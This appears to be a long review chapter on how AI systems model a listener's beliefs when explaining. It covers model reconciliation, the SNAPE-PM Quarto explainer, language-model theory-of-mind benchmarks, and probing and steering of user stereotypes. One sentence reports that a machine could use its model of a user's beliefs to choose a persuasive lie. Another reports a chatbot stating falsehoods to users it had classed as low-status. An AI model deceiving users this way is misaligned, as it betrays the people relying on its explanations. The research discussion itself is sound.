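The smallest correction that explains a plan can stop working when the listener learns more. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) consider a user who later discovers that the robot must lower its body before moving. She still doesn't know that tucking in the arm does this, so she expects a separate step for it, and the plan stops making sense again. The robot can avoid this with a longer explanation, saying both that its body has to be low and that tucking in the arm lowers it. The plan then continues to make sense whatever else she learns about the robot. What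 makes a good explanation therefore depends partly on whether the listener will need it again.

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, apply a similar idea to beliefs in general. In their example, a floor is wet because it rained overnight and the roof has a hole. Bob knows about the hole but not the rain, and Tom knows about the rain but not the hole, so their housemate Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole. Under their definition, a statement explains a fact to someone if, after revising their beliefs to include the statement, that person believes the fact and has no contradictory beliefs. The same statement can therefore explain the fact to one person and not to another, so Mary will choose badly if she is wrong about what either of them knows.

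*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an experimental follow-up with the same main title, tested whether people explain things in this way. The researchers gave students a route through a damaged building and asked them to justify it by correcting a teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 who weren't told to be brief corrected every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 asked to use as little information as possible gave the smallest set of corrections that made the route look best. People can therefore give the smallest correction when they need to be brief, but they didn't usually do so by default. Many students also added written comments, for example comparing the route with an alternative.

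In a second experiment, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available, and could ask for corrections to their own maps. Those who asked usually judged correctly. They also tended to notice when the corrections showed only that a route was possible, so they were not simply calling every route the best. But the researchers had drawn the participants' maps, so the robot's estimate of what each person believed was correct from the start. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use the right correction, but not whether a machine can work out which one they need.

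The original proposal has the same gap. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn the user's model, but they assume it already has one, written in the same formal language as its own. They also assume that the user plans as well as the robot does. A user who can't work out what follows from "the arm has to be tucked in" will need more than the smallest correction. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that people may not find equally small corrections equally useful.

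### Reading a hesitant "mmhm"

If nobody supplies a model of the listener, the machine has to build one from the listener's responses. *Co-constructing Grounded Symbols* (Buschmeier and Kopp, 2013) describes an on-screen agent named Billie that does this while speaking.

In their example, Billie manages a calendar and tells the user that an appointment has simply moved to Thursday. Billie uses "simply" to mean that the time is unchanged, but the user isn't sure of this and responds with a hesitant "mmhm" and a puzzled look. Billie lowers its estimate of her understanding and adds that the appointment is at the same time.

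Billie's model estimates whether the user is in contact, perceives what Billie says, understands it, accepts it and agrees with it. For each of the five, it holds probabilities that the level is low, medium or high. The five are linked in a Bayesian network, so evidence about one changes the estimates of others. Contact affects perception, perception affects understanding, and understanding affects both acceptance and agreement. A sign that the user hasn't understood therefore lowers the estimates of understanding, acceptance and agreement, but has very little effect on contact and perception, because someone can hear well and still be confused.

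Buschmeier and Kopp call this a minimal theory of mind. It is minimal because it estimates how well the user has understood but does not represent what she thinks the appointment is. They set the strength of each influence by hand, based on theory and their experience analysing human conversations, and regard these settings as a starting point for later learning.

### One frown in SNAPE-PM

SNAPE-PM, a more recent system from Kopp's group, explains Quarto and combines estimates of this kind with a record of what the listener has understood. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (Robrecht-Hilbig, Kowalski and Kopp, 2026) presents the system, which extends an earlier one, SNAPE, that had a simpler partner model. SNAPE-PM displays its explanation in speech bubbles, and the listener can click on a happy or unhappy face, type a question, or do nothing.

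The system stores its facts about Quarto in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a fact, such as that Quarto has a strategy. Each fact has a complexity from one to three and a list of other facts that help people understand it. The system also gives each fact a level of understanding, its estimate of how well this listener has grasped the fact.

Four further estimates describe the listener more generally:

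- expertise, meaning familiarity with board games
- cognitive load, or how much of the listener's working memory the explanation is taking up
- attentiveness
- cooperativeness, or willingness to take an active part

These form a *dynamic* Bayesian network, in which each estimate also depends on its previous value, so one unexpected response doesn't erase the evidence from earlier ones.

The remaining part chooses what to say next, using a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action has some probability of leading to each result, and each result has a score. The system can give a new fact, say more about an earlier one, or answer a question. Because the probabilities depend on its estimates of the listener, the system rebuilds this process after each response. It then simulates many possible continuations and picks what scores best.

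Suppose SNAPE-PM outputs the explanation that a player's opponent picks their next piece, and the listener clicks on the unhappy face. The click passes through all three parts of the system. The formulas below come from *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025), an earlier report on the system, but the listener's values are made up for illustration.

As soon as the system stated this fact, it set the fact's level of understanding in the knowledge graph to about 0.55. The unhappy face lowers that level, say to 0.3.

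The Bayesian network uses the same click as evidence about the listener. Any response is a sign of attention, so the estimate of attentiveness rises. The estimate of expertise falls slightly, because the system counts positive responses as a sign of expertise and has not received one. Lower expertise in turn suggests a higher cognitive load. The system also estimates load from how slowly the listener types and how much he deletes, but here he has typed nothing. He hasn't asked a question either, so there is no direct sign of cooperativeness. Say that the estimate of expertise is now 0.4 and that of attentiveness is 0.6.

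The decision process now chooses between explaining the rule further and moving on to a fact about strategy that depends on it. A new fact scores the average level of understanding of the facts it depends on, minus one, so moving on now would score 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Explaining a fact further scores −1 if the system has just stated it, and −2 or less if the system has since moved on to another. Moving on now and returning to the rule later would therefore score −2.7 at best. If explaining the rule now raises its level of understanding to 0.75, that explanation scores −1 and the fact about strategy then scores −0.25, for a total of −1.25. This total is higher, so the system explains the rule further first.

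It can do so in four ways. If U is the present level of understanding, X the listener's expertise and c the complexity of the fact, the new level is:

After a paraphrase or an example: U + (1 − U)/2 + 0.5X/c

After extra information or a comparison with another game: U + (1 − U)/2 + X²/c

The chance that the listener takes it in depends on attentiveness, A. It is (1 + A)/2 for a paraphrase or extra information, and only A for an example or a comparison, which require more attention. For this listener and a fact of complexity two, the results are:

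| What the system could do | Understanding if it gets through | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the rule | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Give an example | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Add extra information | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Compare it with another game | 0.73 | 0.6 |

Paraphrasing is the best option, so the system rewords the rule that the opponent makes the choice. It then raises its estimate of how well the listener understands the rule and waits for the next response.

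If the listener had typed a question instead, a small language model would have identified what he was asking about. To "So it is a game for two?" the system can reply either "Yes" or "Indeed, a game for two". Its formulas favour the short reply when the listener's cognitive load is low and the fuller one when the load is high. Load also limits how much the system says at once. At a load of 0.6, it can give either two simple facts or one fact of medium complexity.

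These formulas make strong assumptions. Stating a fact gives it a level of understanding of at least 0.5, even for a listener with no expertise. A listener who clicks the happy face out of politeness will look like someone who understands the rules and is good at board games. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues based the link between positive responses and expertise on an earlier study in which people who considered themselves more expert gave more positive feedback, but those people had not necessarily understood more.

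### Was it the adapting that helped?

Robrecht and colleagues first tested the system on simulated listeners. One, Hermione, gave feedback 90% of the time, and 90% of that was positive. Explaining the game to Hermione took an average of 135 rounds. Another, Neville, also gave frequent feedback, but 70% of it was negative, and the explanation took 482 rounds. The system also used comparisons more readily with Hermione. This shows that its explanations vary with the listener's responses, but not whether they improve understanding, because simulated listeners have none.

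For the 2026 study, the researchers recruited 199 people online and divided them equally among three versions of the system:

| Version | What it did | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Stated each fact once and accepted no feedback | 80 |
| Knowledge-adaptive | Used feedback to update the level of understanding for each fact, with the four general estimates fixed | 147 |
| Fully adaptive | Used feedback to update everything | 146 |

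Afterwards, the participants answered 32 questions, some about the rules and others about what to do in a particular position. The fully adaptive group scored significantly higher than the baseline group on both general and deep understanding (p = 0.028 and p = 0.036, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The knowledge-adaptive group scored between the two and did not differ significantly from either. The researchers conclude that the fuller partner model lets the system explain more effectively and efficiently than a system that adapts only to the listener's knowledge.

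The results don't support that conclusion. To show that the four general estimates help, the fully adaptive version would have to do better than the knowledge-adaptive one, and it did not reliably do so. Only one of the two versions differed significantly from the baseline, but their scores could still be close to each other. The full version was not noticeably more efficient either, since both took almost the same number of turns. It combined several facts in one turn slightly more often, in 6.5% of turns compared with 5.7%.

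A different problem with the baseline comparison is that the adaptive explanations took longer. Each speech bubble stayed on screen for five to eight seconds, so the baseline explanation lasted roughly seven to 11 minutes and the adaptive ones about 12 to 19, not counting pauses while people typed. The adaptive groups also got paraphrases, examples and answers to their questions, and having to click on faces may have kept them alert. Any of these differences could have improved their scores, even if the system had chosen what to repeat at random.

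A study could separate these effects by showing each listener in a control group the explanation that the system had produced for someone else. Both groups would then get the same number of turns and the same mixture of examples and paraphrases, but only one would get explanations fitted to its own responses. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues summarize an earlier study of the original SNAPE, in which a version that adapted continuously and one that adapted in a fixed way both improved general understanding over a baseline, but only the continuous version significantly improved deep understanding. This is some further evidence for adapting during the explanation, though it again comes from a comparison with a baseline.

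People rated both adaptive versions as more adaptive than the baseline and felt more in control with them, but they found the baseline more consistent. They also found the fully adaptive version less relevant and less well structured than the baseline. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how well they thought they had understood the game.

### What explicit models gain and cost

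When a system has an explicit model of its listener, its designers can find out why it made an odd choice. SNAPE-PM sometimes responded to a question by explaining something else. The researchers could see that it had identified the question correctly, and that it explained something else only when the answer was complex and the listener had not yet understood the facts the answer depended on. A listener would probably have felt ignored, and the researchers now want the system to explain such choices. To learn a human tutor's reasons, they would have had to ask afterwards and rely on the tutor's memory.

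Designers can also change one estimate and leave everything else unchanged. In the example of the unhappy face, raising the listener's expertise from 0.4 to 0.8 makes extra information better than a paraphrase (0.97 compared with 0.85), even though the conversation is the same. Such a change tests whether a representation of the listener affects the explanation, and an explicit model can be designed to pass. The researchers made this kind of change for the knowledge-adaptive version in the study, fixing four estimates and leaving the rest of the system running. They couldn't have done the same with a human explainer, who can't stop noticing on request whether the listener is paying attention.

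A model that people can read and edit may still be inaccurate, and the machine may not use it in the listener's interest. In the original version of model reconciliation, the corrections always agree with the robot's own model. But Sreedharan and colleagues show that a machine could use the same model of the user's beliefs to choose a lie that makes its plan look right.

The main drawback is the work of building the model. For SNAPE-PM, somebody had to list the facts about Quarto, rate their complexity, decide which depend on others, and mark those that have a useful example. Comparisons with chess or tic-tac-toe required further graphs for those games. Quarto is also an unusually convenient subject. Terfloth and colleagues chose it for their own research partly because the explainer can know all of it, which is often not true of more complicated technology. A system that explained tax law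 or a medical diagnosis this way would need a far larger graph, and experts might disagree about what belongs in it.

Explicit models also use only the feedback that their designers planned for. A human explainer would learn a lot from a listener who said "I often play board games" or "Slow down, I think I lost you". Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues give these remarks as examples of feedback that should change the system's estimates but can't yet. The system also can't ask the listener what he has understood, which is the most direct form of monitoring.

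False beliefs remain the hardest part. Suppose a listener thinks that each Quarto player has separate pieces. SNAPE-PM can record that he poorly understands the fact that the players share them, but it cannot record what he believes instead. Model reconciliation can represent that belief, but in its basic form somebody has to supply it. None of these systems can both find out from the conversation what the listener wrongly believes and use that belief to choose what to say.

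A language model could take over some of the work that designers now do by hand. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes *COMPASS*, a system in which an explicit model estimates the user's attention and understanding and chooses the tone, structure and level of detail of an explanation. A language model then writes the explanation to fit. Designers no longer have to prepare the wording, and they can still inspect the estimates that guide it. But they still have to decide what to estimate, and attention and understanding are again general levels that leave out what the user believes. A study with 32 people gave some early evidence about how users see these explanations, but the paper describes the system as a proof of concept and calls for longer and more detailed studies.

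## Can language models work out what someone else believes?

Anyone can give a language model a story about two people and a missing object and ask what one of them believes, without writing out that person's beliefs in advance. Researchers have therefore tested language models on written versions of the tasks psychologists give to children.

### The bag of popcorn

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tried false-belief tasks on several models. In one, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. Kosinski had GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. For a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so its answers distinguished what was in the bag from what Sam believed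 was in it. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-3.5 got 93% of Kosinski's tasks right, about the level of a nine-year-old. Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts these tests as valid should accept that such models have theory of mind.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories slightly so that the character no longer had any reason to be wrong. In his best-known version, the bag is made of transparent plastic "so you can see what is inside". Sam finds it and reads the label, as before, but she can also see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 95% to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn".

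Ullman also had the model continue a second sentence, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating what is in it. This time the model ranked "popcorn" above "chocolate", 58% to 36%, so its answers to two questions about the same belief were incompatible. An accidental extra space before one sentence of the story was enough to reverse the second answer.

Other changes had similar effects. GPT-3.5 still favoured "chocolate" when Sam couldn't read, and when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the misleading label herself. In a version of the Sally and Anne story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave "basket" a 99% probability, although Mark had just taken it out. A model would make this mistake if it had learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

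Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the easy answers.

There are two good replies to Ullman. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly. On this view, the models had more trouble with common sense about transparent containers than with beliefs.

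The other reply is that people make these mistakes too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on five kinds of test. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, both people and models were nearly perfect. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people who tried these failed on half of them. A model's failure on an altered story that people also get wrong is poor evidence that the model lacks something people have.

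Strachan and colleagues also used stories about tactless remarks. In one, Lisa calls her friend's bedroom curtains horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. The researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not give enough information, which counted as wrong. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, but the correct answer was always "no", and follow-up tests suggested that the model was simply biased towards attributing ignorance. The novice tutors had the opposite bias, and their scores were misleading for the same reason.

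### Models that reason before they answer

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four of these models: GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 mini, and Anthropic's Claude, which they also ran with its reasoning switched off. All of them solved the basic Sally and Anne stories. Because newer models might have seen Ullman's stories in training, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In several of these, a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains children's toys. The table gives the average score on the two questions about each story.

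| Story | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is see-through | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| The character can't read the sign | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The character packed and labelled the box | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| An object moves between transparent containers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
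| An object moves from the top of one thing to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are for single stories, so small differences mean little. But the reasoning models mostly solved the kind of problem that GPT-3.5 had failed, and Claude did better with reasoning than without it.

In the story from the last row, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase before Adu comes back. All the models answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. De Haan and colleagues counted this as wrong, since the flower is in plain view, and suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene.

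The story itself may explain the models' answers, though. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room. The new version omits this but includes the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could take the question to be about where Adu expects the flower to be as he walks in, which would make "on the chest" correct. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so nobody knows how many readers would answer as the models did.

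They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they were already capable of finding. In one example that supports this, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that he would believe the label over his own memory. When asked why, it reversed its answer and correctly explained that Jake knew what he had packed.

Prompts can have a similar effect on older models. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, had models write down what a character knows and doesn't know before answering. One of their tests was FANToM, a set of conversations in which people leave, miss something and come back. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 52.5% of the false-belief questions correctly when asked directly, 76.8% when told to think step by step, and 91.5% with Jeon and Lee's prompt. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect how the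 researchers prompted the model more than what it can do.

Reasoning models can also treat true beliefs as false. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of the Sally and Anne task, which includes characters whose beliefs are true. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions correctly, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. o1-preview had the higher average, but an explainer with this pattern would keep correcting mistakes that the listener had not made. Models may also not need a mechanism specific to minds to pass false-belief tasks. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found parts of a model that track any mismatch between a representation and the world.

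### Beliefs that change

A listener's beliefs should change during an explanation, but most of these stories come with questions about a single moment. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested whether models can follow the change. In one test conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that the restaurant will take same-day bookings. The manager tells him that it needs 24 hours' notice. The model is then asked what Alex believed before this or what he believes now, and has to pick from four options.

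Six models averaged 63.9% on Alex's present belief and 27.7% on Alex's earlier one, where guessing would give 25%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.3% and 40.9%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 12.1% on the earlier belief. A model that does so much worse than guessing must often be choosing a particular wrong answer, most likely Alex's present belief.

This weakness would matter in teaching. A tutor who remembers that a pupil used to think Quarto players had separate pieces can make sense of the pupil's early moves and point out what has changed. But the results don't show whether today's leading models have the same weakness, because the six models tested were small or already old when the study appeared. A language model also wrote the conversations, and no people took the test for comparison.

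### Stating a belief and acting on it

Language models can correctly answer what a character knows and still mispredict what the character will do, according to the summary of Yuling Gu and colleagues' SimpleToM benchmark in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). Suppose a model reads that a meeting has moved to another room and that Maria has not heard. It might correctly answer that Maria doesn't know, and then predict that she will go to the new room.

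Matthew Riemer and colleagues draw a related distinction between literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about other people's minds or predict their behaviour, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. An explainer needs the functional kind, because a chatbot that can report that its user has misunderstood a rule doesn't help the user if it explains the next rule anyway. Several models scored much higher on literal questions than on tasks that required them to use the answers in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in an environment.

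Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, compared the two abilities more directly. They placed the model in a Sally and Anne story and asked it to make characters hold particular beliefs. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but could not persuade them by talking. To make Olivia think that the coffee machine is still in the kitchen, for instance, a model can let her see it there, send her out and then move the machine. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story whose events had already produced the required beliefs, then answered questions about them.

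The researchers tested models on 440 tasks that involved false beliefs. To pass a task, a model had to answer every question about it correctly or achieve every part of the goal at the same time.

| | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

These four models scored about the same when they answered questions, with GPT-5 slightly behind the others. When the models had to act, GPT-5 passed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 40 people who tried this version scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

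Even on individual tasks, GPT-5's answers to questions only weakly predicted whether it could bring about a certain belief by acting. It succeeded in 82% of the tasks where it had answered the questions correctly, and in 73% of those where it had got a question wrong.

The other models may have scored lower than GPT-5 because they were worse at planning, rather than because they failed to use what they knew about beliefs. Acting takes planning, since a step that gives one character the right belief can give another the wrong one. A model could understand what each character would come to believe and still lose track of the plan.

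An explainer's goals also differ from those in the table. Explaining is meant to give people true beliefs, mostly by showing them things, whereas producing a false belief requires controlling what they see. Both the models and the people were better at producing true beliefs. However, Slater and colleagues' characters always went where the model sent them and noticed whatever was in front of them, and a teacher can't count on students to do either.

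### The curse of knowledge in models

In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported that language models often failed to acknowledge a false belief when the speaker stated it as their own, a failure especially relevant to explaining. Suppose a user writes "I believe that each Quarto player has separate pieces" and then asks whether they believe this. The answer is yes, whatever the rules of Quarto are. A failing model denies that the user believes it, or corrects the claim instead of answering the question.

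The user may need the correction, and developers train chatbots to correct false statements, so this failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't represent the belief. But a chatbot that goes straight to the facts skips what the user thinks, which is often where an explanation has to start.

Zhang's October 2026 study tested whether language models, including several from the current generation, can set aside information they have. In computer games and simulations, a language model often writes a character's lines, and its input includes things the character can't know. In Zhang's opening example, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The character shouldn't be able to answer, even though the model can read Spanish.

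A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so Zhang gave every scene a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. The score is the percentage of replies that use the scene's own secret, minus the percentage that use the twin's. Lucky guesses cancel out, and a score of 100 means that the secret got into every reply. These are the scores when the companion asked what the others had said:

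| | Character doesn't know the language | Character can't hear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Average of 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

Most of the 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered correctly when asked separately whether the character had heard and understood the speech. But they leaked the secret just as often in scenes where they got this right. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then gave the envelope's location.

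Keysar and colleagues' participants likewise didn't always use what they knew about the director. The cause may be different in models. Zhang suggests that it is their training on a great deal of fiction, in which authors often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that the characters missed. In line with this, the smaller models leaked nearly as much when Zhang had them write the line in the role of the scene's author.

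The best models in the table can keep a character's knowledge separate from their own. They did this without becoming evasive, passing on the information in about 99% of the scenes where the character was entitled to it. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose score for unknown languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0.

However, some models' good behaviour depended on incidental details of the input. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, worsened from 0 to 62 when Zhang changed only the layout of the information about the scene. A combination of such changes took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A model that does well in one format may therefore do badly in another, although the strongest models did well in both formats that Zhang compared.

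The most reliable way to prevent leaks was to keep the secret out of the model's input. When the program running the scene replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, the open-weight models' leaks fell to zero. Filtering worked less well when the models did it themselves, because they also removed things the character knew. Jeon and Lee found the same problem when models had to delete the events a character had missed.

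A chatbot explaining Quarto can't use this remedy, because it needs to know the rules to explain them. It has to use what it knows while working out how the game looks to someone who doesn't know the rules. Zhang's test covers only part of this, since a model that avoids leaking a secret may still be bad at noticing that it has skipped a step a beginner needs.

### What the stories leave out

In most of these tests, the model only reads a story, such as the one about Sam and the bag or the one about Alex and his booking, and nobody in the story relies on the model to understand them. Slater and colleagues' models could act, but the characters they dealt with never spoke.

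The stories also state facts that someone inferring another person's beliefs would normally have to find out, such as that Sam can't see into the bag or that John was at school when the cat moved. Someone learning Quarto doesn't say which rules he has missed, so the explainer has to infer it. The tutors studied by Jeong and colleagues would surely have passed the Sally and Anne task, but they rarely noticed their own pupils' false beliefs.

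A model also gets no sign that it has misjudged a character, and it can't ask the character questions. GPT-4 lost marks for answering that it was unclear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. If Lisa had been the user, that uncertainty would have been a good reason to ask her.

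## Do language models hold a picture of the listener inside them?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it represents what a listener believes, because pattern matching could produce the same answers. But they can inspect and change what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

A language model might hold several kinds of information about a user. One is a stereotype, a set of fixed traits attributed to the user, like the Quarto explainer's first guess that her listener had played board games. Another is a record of what was said, such as the questions the user asked. The model might also hold an estimate of what the user currently understands. Of the three, only the estimate could show an explainer what a listener is still confused about and when that confusion ends.

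### How to look inside

A language model splits its input into words or parts of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through dozens of layers, which recalculate it using the text that came before. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier in the text. These lists are the model's internal activity.

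Suppose researchers want to know whether this activity contains the user's level of education. They collect conversations with users whose education they know, run the model on them, and save the activity at a chosen point. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from the activity. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

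p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activity, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. If the activity were only two numbers, (1.5, 1), with weights (2, −1) and b = 0, the total would be 2 and the probability of a college education would be 0.88. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they didn't use for training.

A good score shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) draws this distinction and lists ways to test for use, all of which involve changing the model's internal activity and observing the output.

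One way is steering, which pushes the activity in a chosen direction while the model writes. In the example with two numbers, subtracting the weights changes the activity to (−0.5, 2) and lowers the probability of a college education to 0.05. If the model's answers then become simpler, the information probably affects them. Researchers should also try an equally large push in a random direction, because any large push might change the answers. Another way is patching, which replaces the activity at one point with activity from a different text.

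Steering can fail even when a probe succeeds. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a case in two small models that answered medical questions. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the information the probe found, because the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

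Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a stereotype of the user in Llama-2-13B-chat, a chatbot from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, with instructions to make the trait show. After each conversation they added the start of a chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on Llama's internal activity at that point. The best probe for each trait was correct on about 94% to 98% of new conversations.

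The added words might have led the chatbot to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. But probes that read the activity at the end of the user's own last message were nearly as accurate, at 91% to 96%.

The researchers then used these probes to steer the chatbot. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and had the chatbot answer each question under opposite settings, such as a college education and only some schooling. GPT-4 had to match each answer to its setting, and did so correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait.

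When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its internal representation of the user's status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available. The question was the same, so the internal change must have caused the difference. This is good causal evidence that the chatbot had a stereotype of its user and that the stereotype affected its answers, including what it presented as fact.

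It is less clear how well the chatbot judged real people. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the chatbot's guesses about them during a conversation and let them change those guesses. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what users reported 78% of the time. But all 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

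The chatbot's wrong guesses about users still affected its answers. One man who had not mentioned his gender saw that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, and it kept suggesting dresses. When he set his status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

More recent research has gone beyond demographic traits. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers read and rewrote what several families of models had inferred about the user. Changing the intent a model had inferred changed whether it refused the same request.

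The user's expertise matters more for explaining. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), steering models towards expertise raised the reading level of their answers, and steering them the other way lowered it. An explainer could use a setting like this to choose between plain and technical language, but not to work out which rule of Quarto a beginner had misunderstood.

*Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) uses a more detailed description of the audience, with 1,250 attributes such as "The author understands aerodynamics". The researchers identified the attributes typical of each group, such as pilots or biologists, from 500 answers per group on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The result is still a stereotype, though a well-informed one, because it describes a typical pilot. The researchers also chose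 the group themselves, so the method does not show that a model can work out what a particular reader knows.

### Finding the right part of the story

The text of a conversation stays in a chatbot's input, so the chatbot doesn't have to memorize it, but it does have to find the right part when it needs it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B, another Meta model, does this with short stories.

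In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither container is see-through. The model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, it does so in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number one of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number two.
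2. It attaches copies of the marks for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own mark, "drink two".
3. When it reaches the question, it brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the end of the question. It looks back for the place in the story with matching marks and retrieves "drink two".
4. It looks back again, this time for the word marked "drink two", and retrieves "coffee".

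The researchers call this a lookback. It works much like a cloakroom, where an attendant pins half a ticket to your coat and gives you the other half, so the coat can be found later by matching the two. In step 3, the marks for Carla and the cup are the ticket and "drink two" is the coat. In step 4, "drink two" becomes the ticket for "coffee". Labelling things this way makes sense for a model that reads the story before the question, when any of the drinks could turn out to be the one it needs.

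The best evidence for these steps comes from patching. The researchers took a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so that the correct answer is "tea". They copied the activity at the end of that story's question to the same point in the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 such cases, which suggests that the activity already represented the word itself by then.

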